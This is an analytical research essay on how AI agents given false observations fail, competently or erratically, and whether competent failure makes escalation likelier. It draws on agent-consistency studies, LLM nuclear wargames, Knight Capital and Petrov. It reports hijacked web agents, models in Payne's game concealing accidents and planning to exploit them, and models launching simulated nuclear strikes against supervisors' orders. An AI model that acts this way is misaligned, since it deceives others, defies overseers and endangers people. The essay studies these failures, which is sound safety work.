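Several papers from 2026 have run agents repeatedly on longer tasks, in some cases with newer models, although none of them appears to repeat the division into bias and variance. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks in four domains in stages. In the embodied domain, where the agent acts in a physical setting, the success rates and their standard deviations over three runs were:

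| Task length | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% ± 6.4 | 96.3% ± 6.4 |
| Second | 40.7% ± 17.0 | 25.9% ± 6.4 |
| Third | 25.9% ± 23.1 | 11.1% ± 11.1 |
| Longest | 7.4% ± 6.4 | 3.7% ± 6.4 |

The results varied most on tasks of intermediate length, though the standard deviations are rough because there were only three runs. A success rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to vary, so the low spread on the longest tasks shows that the agents nearly always failed, but they may have failed in a different way each time.

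*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) addresses that question more directly by comparing each run with the sequence of tools that successful runs usually share. Across 11 model families, models that sometimes solved a task varied most in how closely they followed this sequence. Models that always failed varied less, which the paper interprets as consistently taking the wrong path. These results fit the suggestion that scatter on hard tasks often indicates partial ability.

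More capable agents also seem more consistent overall. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted 50 software tasks five times each. Claude's behaviour varied least between runs, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. On ten of the tasks, Claude solved 58 per cent, GPT-5 32 per cent and Llama 4 per cent. This comparison covers successful runs as well as failures, so it is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues. A model's total variance can fall while variance makes up a larger share of its remaining errors.

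There is also evidence of consistent error. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models systematically predicted that scientific advances would become public later than they did. The median error ranged from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o. These errors are consistent across different questions, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same question. A model could therefore be late on average and still give a different date each time it is asked the same question.

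*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) examined consistency within a single run, using the explanations that failed agents gave for their decisions. The agents with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves in 0.43 per cent of cases, and those with the densest in 1.89 per cent. This is in the same direction as the result on length, but the correlation was only 0.040, so the density of an agent's reasoning barely predicts whether it will contradict itself.

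### Consistent failure without skill

Hägele and colleagues did not manipulate any observations, so their results don't show how a deceived agent would fail. Nor do bias and variance correspond to competent and incompetent failure, though they partly encourage that reading by linking bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. A robot that falls over in the same way every time has high bias and no skill. The Pong agent that averaged the worst possible score under an untargeted attack must have lost practically every game by the maximum margin. Its results had almost no variance, but they are not evidence that it was pursuing another goal.

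An agent can also reach the same wrong outcome by different routes. Whether it then counts as consistent depends on what the investigator records, and the outcome matters more than the route for judging competence. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) had models repeat 19 tasks with simulated tools. On scales where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 for similarity between runs, but the inputs to those tools scored only 0.69. A hijacked web agent may look erratic if the investigator records every keystroke, even if it changes the user's e-mail address to the attacker's in every run.

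Even when measured on outcomes, error-incoherence can mislead if the deception works only some of the time. With the false "Safe to land" sign in place, the drone described earlier chose the hazardous roof in 92 per cent of runs. There were only two roofs, so its error-incoherence was 0.08, the share of runs in which it chose correctly. If the sign had worked in only 10 per cent of runs, error-incoherence would have been 0.90, even though the drone's wrong choices would still have been false-belief failures.

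False observations can also reverse the effect of skill. Take the earlier ship that a false position reading puts 500 metres off its planned line, and let s be the typical distance it strays, in either direction, from where its controller is aiming. Measured from the planned line, the bias² is 500² and the variance is s², so

error-incoherence = s² ÷ (500² + s²)

A helmsman with a typical error of 200 metres scores 0.14, and an autopilot with a typical error of 10 metres scores 0.0004. The autopilot scores lower because better control reduces the variance but not the bias. In the experiment with small networks, by contrast, bias shrank faster than variance, but those networks were not given false observations. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate in capable models whose training objective was badly specified, and a persistent false observation should have a similar effect.

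This also limits one of the study's remedies, which is to average the answers from several attempts. With o4-mini, averaging reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. Averaging would help with scattered errors, but ten autopilots given the same false reading would all steer the same wrong course.

The effect of a long task on a deceived language model is harder to predict. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that most of the scatter occurs because important information loses its influence as a run gets longer. The post offers this as a prediction, without experimental support. If it is right, a lie told once at the start should also lose its influence, and a deceived agent would gradually become scattered. Claude Mythos 5, however, kept to one plan, and to the idea of a simulation, for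 well over a thousand actions.

### Measuring agents under attack

Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to apply the measure to deceived agents. It would use tasks with few possible outcomes, such as which door a parcel reaches or which product an agent buys. Each agent would attempt each task at least 30 times under each of four conditions: true observations, random changes, an untargeted attack and a coherent falsehood. The falsehood would have to be the same in every run, because otherwise variation in the attack would look like variation in the agent.

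The researchers would then need a measurement besides error-incoherence. Before the runs, they would write down the outcome that would be correct if the falsehood were true. Afterwards, they would calculate the error against that outcome for the failed runs only. In the earlier warehouse example, the robots should deliver to door A but their shifted map leads to door B, so the researchers would measure the error against delivery to door B.

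| What the robot does | Error-incoherence, for door A | Error against door B, failed runs only | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drops the parcel at the entrance | 0 | 2.00 | Flailing, consistently |
| Always delivers to B | 0 | 0 | False-belief failure |
| Delivers equally often to B, to C and to the floor | 0.33 | 1.33 | Flailing, scattered |
| Delivers to A half the time and to B half the time | 0.50 | 0 | False-belief failure, in half the runs |

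Error-incoherence alone gives the first two robots the same score and makes the last one look the most confused. The second measurement separates the robots that act on the false map from those that have lost their skill. The researchers would still need the restoration test to rule out the possibility that a robot had simply learned to go to B.

The final step would be to lengthen the tasks. If longer tasks make deceived agents less consistent, as they seem to do with other agents, the error measured against door B should rise with length. If the agents instead act consistently on the falsehood, that error should stay close to the error that undeceived agents make on the real goal. With 50 tasks at each of three lengths, the experiment would take 18,000 runs per model, not much more than the 15,000 that Hägele and colleagues collected from each model on SWE-bench alone.

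## Whether competent failure is the likelier cause of escalation

Most of the failures described so far hurt a bystander or the agent's own operator. When two sides are already in conflict, a mistaken act can do further damage because the other side may respond to it. Escalation is a step by one side that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict and invites a stronger response. A deceived agent is plausibly more likely to cause escalation if it still acts competently than if it acts incompetently, but there is little evidence for this.

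### The argument in four steps

A mistaken act leads to escalation only if several things happen. It has to harm or threaten the other side, and the other side has to take it for a deliberate act. It has to continue long enough to draw a reply. Finally, its own side has to fail to stop it or disown it in time. If h, d, c and u are the chances of these four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened, then

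chance of escalation = h × d × c × u

Two hypothetical patrol boats near a disputed sea border both receive false position readings. The first boat's autopilot follows the readings as smoothly as the yacht's crew did. The second boat's control system breaks down on the strange input, and the boat turns in circles. The first boat is more likely to cross the border. It arrives at normal speed on a steady course, as a boat under orders would, and keeps going. Its headquarters sees it on its planned line, so nobody calls it back. The circling boat may never reach the border. It looks broken to anyone with radar, and its own crew will notice the fault at once.

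The argument is strong because the chances multiply. If skill only doubles each of the four chances, from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of escalation rises sixteenfold, from 0.8 to 13 per cent.

The first step has some experimental support, since hijacked web agents often failed to finish the attacker's task. The others are more doubtful. A single grave act, such as a missile launch, can provoke a response even if nothing follows it. Whether an act looks deliberate depends partly on the observer, and a frightened observer may see intention in almost anything. A skilled agent may also be able to notice that something is wrong.

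### Simulated nuclear crises

The best evidence on how an opponent interprets unintended acts comes from a game in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers against each other. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and State Beta had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

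On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender (−95) through a return to pre-crisis positions (0), all-out conventional war (100) and a limited nuclear strike (450) to strategic nuclear war (1,000). The models saw the verbal descriptions but not the numbers. The side that took the higher step generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

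At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but the rules rewarded escalation, so that figure is weak evidence of what the models would do in a real crisis. How the models interpreted each other is more informative, because the rules did not reward any particular interpretation.

### How well the models predicted each other

Payne compared each forecast with what the opponent then did. In the table, a positive bias means that the model expected less aggression than it met:

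| Model | Average error, in ladder points | Bias | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Average error when too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 172 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 135 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 179 |

The steps on the ladder are uneven, so the averages mix slight and grave mistakes. An error of 85 points covers most of the distance between standing down and all-out conventional war, but near the top of the ladder it is less than the step from threatening cities (850) to a final warning (950).

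Whether an agent overestimates or underestimates its opponent's aggression seems to matter more than the size of the error. GPT-5.2 tended to expect restraint, and in games without a deadline it was restrained itself and lost every game against the other two models. Gemini tended to expect more aggression than it met, which Payne thinks may explain its own aggressive replies. A false picture of an opponent can therefore make an agent more restrained or more aggressive. If an agent is deceived into thinking its opponent is harmless, it may do too little, and the opponent may be the one that escalates.

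In one game, for example, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 issued a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude had accurate information about every earlier move, but it wrongly assumed that GPT-5.2 would stay restrained when the deadline arrived.

Better forecasters did not consistently escalate more. Claude was the best forecaster and made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent of its games, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 29 per cent for Gemini, but it never started a strategic nuclear war. Gemini was the worst forecaster and the only model that deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. Deadlines mattered at least as much as forecasting skill. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its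 games with one. A comparison of only three models can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of each model's training.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne's game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which meant announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration or anything higher, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The model whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

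Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected models were asked to consider telling their opponents, but none did. Some planned to benefit from the confusion. Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was. According to Payne, the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

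The strongest evidence against the second step of the argument is that these escalations looked deliberate even though a random process produced them. An erratic agent might therefore be just as provocative as a competent one.

However, Payne illustrates the misreadings only with quotations and doesn't count how many of the 46 accidents an opponent misread. The opponents also had reason to assume intent. Payne's figures imply that roughly 105 of about 650 actions went at least 50 points beyond the model's signal. Even if all 46 accidents were among them, more than half of these overshoots were deliberate, so an opponent who always assumed intent would usually have been right. In one quotation, Gemini complains that Claude had exceeded its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 0.2 per cent.

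The game also couldn't test incoherent failures, because every option on the ladder is a coherent act of state. An accident could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear test, but not into contradictory orders or missiles fired at empty sea. The accidents therefore look like competent failures from the outside, even though chance caused them. They suggest that an opponent will misread an unintended act that makes sense, but don't show that it would misread one that makes no sense.

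Opponents sometimes made the reverse mistake. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept escalating further than it had announced and concluded that Claude might be unable to control this, but Payne interprets Claude's conduct as a deliberate strategy. Skilful aggression does not always look deliberate, so skill may raise the chance of the second step less than the patrol boat case suggests.

Accidents also caused GPT-5.2's two most extreme outcomes. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in another, and both times an accident turned its choice into strategic nuclear war. Both accidents happened on the last turn, so there was no time for a reply. They could have this effect only because GPT-5.2 had deliberately escalated to within three steps of the top of the escalation scale.

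Payne does not report whether opponents responded more strongly to accidents than to deliberate moves. They de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, but he does not separate the accidental actions from the deliberate ones. Comparing the two would be a simple and useful addition to his results.

### An unfounded warning in the briefing

Payne's First Strike scenario comes close to giving the models a false observation. The briefing told a model that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, although the opponent had not yet made a move. It also said that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would be annihilated.

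Gemini waged strategic nuclear war by turn 4. If it did so because it believed the briefing, this would be a false-belief failure that escalated as far as the game allowed. But Gemini also cited real events in its explanation. GPT-5.2 had issued final nuclear warnings for three turns in a row while using more and more nuclear force.

Claude received the same kind of briefing and opened by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. It pointed out that its intelligence service had only moderate confidence, with significant gaps, and that acting on a mistaken report could trigger the war it wanted to prevent. It later escalated too, and won. Payne did not run the scenario with an accurate briefing, so the results cannot show how much of either model's behaviour the warning caused.

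### Randomness in other wargames

The modern series of such experiments began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024). As Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, eight copies of a model each governed a nation for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 kinds of action. The experiment tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, all now long out of date. Every model escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. The most escalatory was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. This is weak evidence that escalation can come from incomplete training, but training on human feedback makes a model both more restrained and better at following a task, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

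Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and varied its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. They also tried asking the model to write private notes before acting, either on balancing its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions or on how to de-escalate. Each figure comes from ten simulations:

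| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Temperature 1.0, notes on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Temperature 1.0, notes on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Removing randomness nearly halved escalation, which suggests that much of it came from random actions rather than steady pursuit of an aggressive goal. The scoring contributes to this because it takes thirty of the most peaceful actions, at −2 points each, to cancel out one nuclear strike, at 60. An agent that acts more randomly will therefore tend to score higher even if it has no hostile aim. This may also be true of real conflicts, where a single attack can outweigh many friendly gestures. But a low temperature makes a model more predictable without necessarily making it more skilful, and the experiment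 used only one weak model.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the danger was described, and asked every question five times. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

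The two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, were also the two least consistent. For 78 per cent of its nuclear answers, DeepSeek gave a non-nuclear answer to the same question in at least one other attempt. Used as an adviser, it might recommend a nuclear threat one day and diplomacy the next on the same facts. Because consistency is different from skill, this inconsistency does not by itself count against the claim that skill drives escalation. Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, recommended the actual use of nuclear weapons most often, although in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent.

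The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. These sentences did not deceive the models about the situation, because they were part of an invented scenario and the models had no accurate version to compare them with.

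*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a study by Xu and colleagues (2025) of 12 models, including o1 and o3-mini. Some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce such behaviour. This gives some support to the claim that more capable agents remain dangerous, but not to the stronger claim that capability makes them more dangerous.

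### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies gave agents false observations and then compared how often competent and incompetent failures led to escalation. Payne used accidents to change what the agents did, but still reported every resulting action correctly. His models sent each other misleading signals, but according to his fullest description of a turn, each side saw the other's signal only on the following turn, next to the action that contradicted it.

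Related experiments manipulate other variables. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same invented history of nine escalating rounds and asks for a decision in the tenth, varying only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on Rivera and colleagues' method to measure legal and moral risks.

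*Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two models, hides information without falsifying it. In all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear launch, only the eventual winner launched, and did so once. The loser never learned that a missile was on its way. The game has a warning signal for this, but it never went off in any recorded match, so the matches don't show whether a warning, true or false, would provoke a counter-launch.

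The claim about escalation therefore rests on inference. It combines findings about deceived agents, most of which had no opponent, with findings from wargames in which agents had opponents but nobody deceived them. Researchers could fairly easily study deception and opponents together, because Payne has published his code. They could falsify the reports that one side receives, giving it a coherent false story in some games and contradictory reports in others, and compare how often a crisis follows. They would need more options than Payne's ladder offers, so that an agent's confusion could show in its actions, and many more games. If the true rates were 1 and 15 per cent, 100 games of each kind would produce about 1 and 15 escalations, but 21 games in total would probably be too few to show the difference.

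### A trading system that did not know when to stop

The most serious objection to the argument is that a malfunction can do enormous harm even when the system isn't pursuing any goal. On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a fault in its automatic order router, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

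The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of its program, called Power Peg, once counted the shares bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 and moved the counting function elsewhere in 2005, but left the rest of the old code in place. In July 2012 the company installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

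When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old code, which kept sending orders regardless of how many had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

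In this case, several steps of the argument held without any skilful pursuit of a goal. The trades did great harm, and they continued because the program could not detect that the orders had been filled. A well-functioning agent would have stopped after filling the 212 orders, so the malfunction caused the persistence. The error also escaped correction. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails referring to the fault before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Managers then watched the unwanted shares accumulate on a monitoring screen that could not halt trading. Knight later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

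Yet the router was not flailing like the falling runner or the upside-down agent. It placed each order correctly and very quickly, and only the instruction to stop was missing. A router that garbled its orders would have lost much less, because the exchanges would presumably have rejected them. The case shows that an agent can do great harm without a goal, but it may still need working skills and access to something valuable.

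The Knight case also stops short of escalation. Most of the loss fell on Knight. Prices moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks, which gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. The SEC order doesn't mention anyone mistaking the trades for an attack and retaliating. A stock market has no opposing side that watches for hostile intent. If the same fault had occurred in a system that controlled drones near a border, the people watching would have been much more suspicious.

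### A warning that an officer did not believe

A capable agent may also recognise a false observation and not act on it. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green recount in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the system gave the alarm its highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for alerting the Soviet leadership to an attack, but he reported a malfunction.

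Petrov had skill, a false observation and a clear task, which are the conditions for a false-belief failure, but the failure did not occur. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50 and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", so he did not know the alarm was false. At even odds, accuracy alone favours neither choice, so his decision not to report an attack must have depended partly on how he weighed a false alarm against a missed attack. An automatic system with the same estimate but a rule to report any threat above, say, 10 per cent would have reported the attack.

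*Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) uses the incident to question whether following protocol is always desirable. It argues that delegating a launch decision to a computer weakens human inhibitions further, because the president only decides in advance that the machine should follow the rules if something happens, and never authorises a particular launch.

Some language models have shown caution like Petrov's. Claude doubted its intelligence reports in Payne's game, and some Claude models held back from targets that they recognised as real. But an agent's ability to carry out a task is separate from its readiness to question the task's premise. Petrov's case shows that a skilled agent can resist a false warning, but it is a single case that became famous because it ended well, so it isn't evidence of how often skilled agents do so.

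An agent that recognises the deception has not been fooled, so it doesn't count as a competent failure. Such caution reduces the number of failures but doesn't make the remaining ones safer. The argument about skill can therefore be right about agents that are fooled, even if the most capable agents are fooled less often.

### Risk per failure and total risk

The claim that competent failure is the more likely cause of escalation can mean that a single competent failure is more likely to lead to escalation than a single incompetent one, or that competent failures cause more escalations in total. Whether the second is true also depends on how common each kind of failure is.

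Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that false observations fool agents in 100 episodes. In 90 of them the agent flails, and in 10 it fails competently. If 1 per cent of the first kind and 15 per cent of the second escalate, the expected numbers of escalations are

90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and 10 × 0.15 = 1.5

Flailing is nine times as common as competent failure, so competent failure causes more escalations only if its risk per episode is more than nine times as high. For example, if 1 per cent of 90 flailing episodes and 8 per cent of 10 competent failures led to escalation, flailing would cause an average of 0.9 escalations and competent failure 0.8.

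The factor changes quickly with the share of failures that are competent. The last column below returns to the four steps of the argument and gives the factor by which skill would have to raise each one, if it raised them all equally:

| Share of failures that are competent | Risk per episode must be higher by more than | Increase needed at each of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times | 2.1 times |
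| 10% | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| 25% | 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | Any amount | Any amount |

A 1.7-fold increase at each step does not seem far-fetched for the two patrol boats. The same overall increase would be harder to reach if an opponent interpreted erratic acts as hostile just as readily as competent ones, because the second step would then contribute nothing and each of the other three would have to increase by a factor of about 2.1.

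The result is also sensitive to small changes in the invented rates. If nervous opponents misread flailing slightly more often and 2 per cent of those episodes escalated, flailing would cause 1.8 escalations, more than competent failure. If half of the agents that would have failed competently noticed the deception and held back, as Petrov did, competent failure would cause only 0.75. The count also treats all escalations as equally bad, which may be wrong when a fault unfolds as fast as Knight Capital's did.

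Nobody has measured these rates, so the claim about totals has much weaker support than the claim about single failures. The share of competent failures will also vary with the kind of agent and who is deceiving it. It was close to zero in many attacks on agents playing Atari games, where the attacker wanted only a low score, and would be close to one for a ship's autopilot given false readings that drift slowly and smoothly.

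More capable agents could change both the number of failures and their mix. Suppose a new generation of agents is fooled half as often, in 50 episodes, but fails competently in 20 of them and flails in 30. If competent failure still leads to escalation 15 per cent of the time and flailing 1 per cent, the expected number of escalations is 3.0 from competent failure and 0.3 from flailing. The total rises from 2.4 to 3.3 despite the drop in failures.
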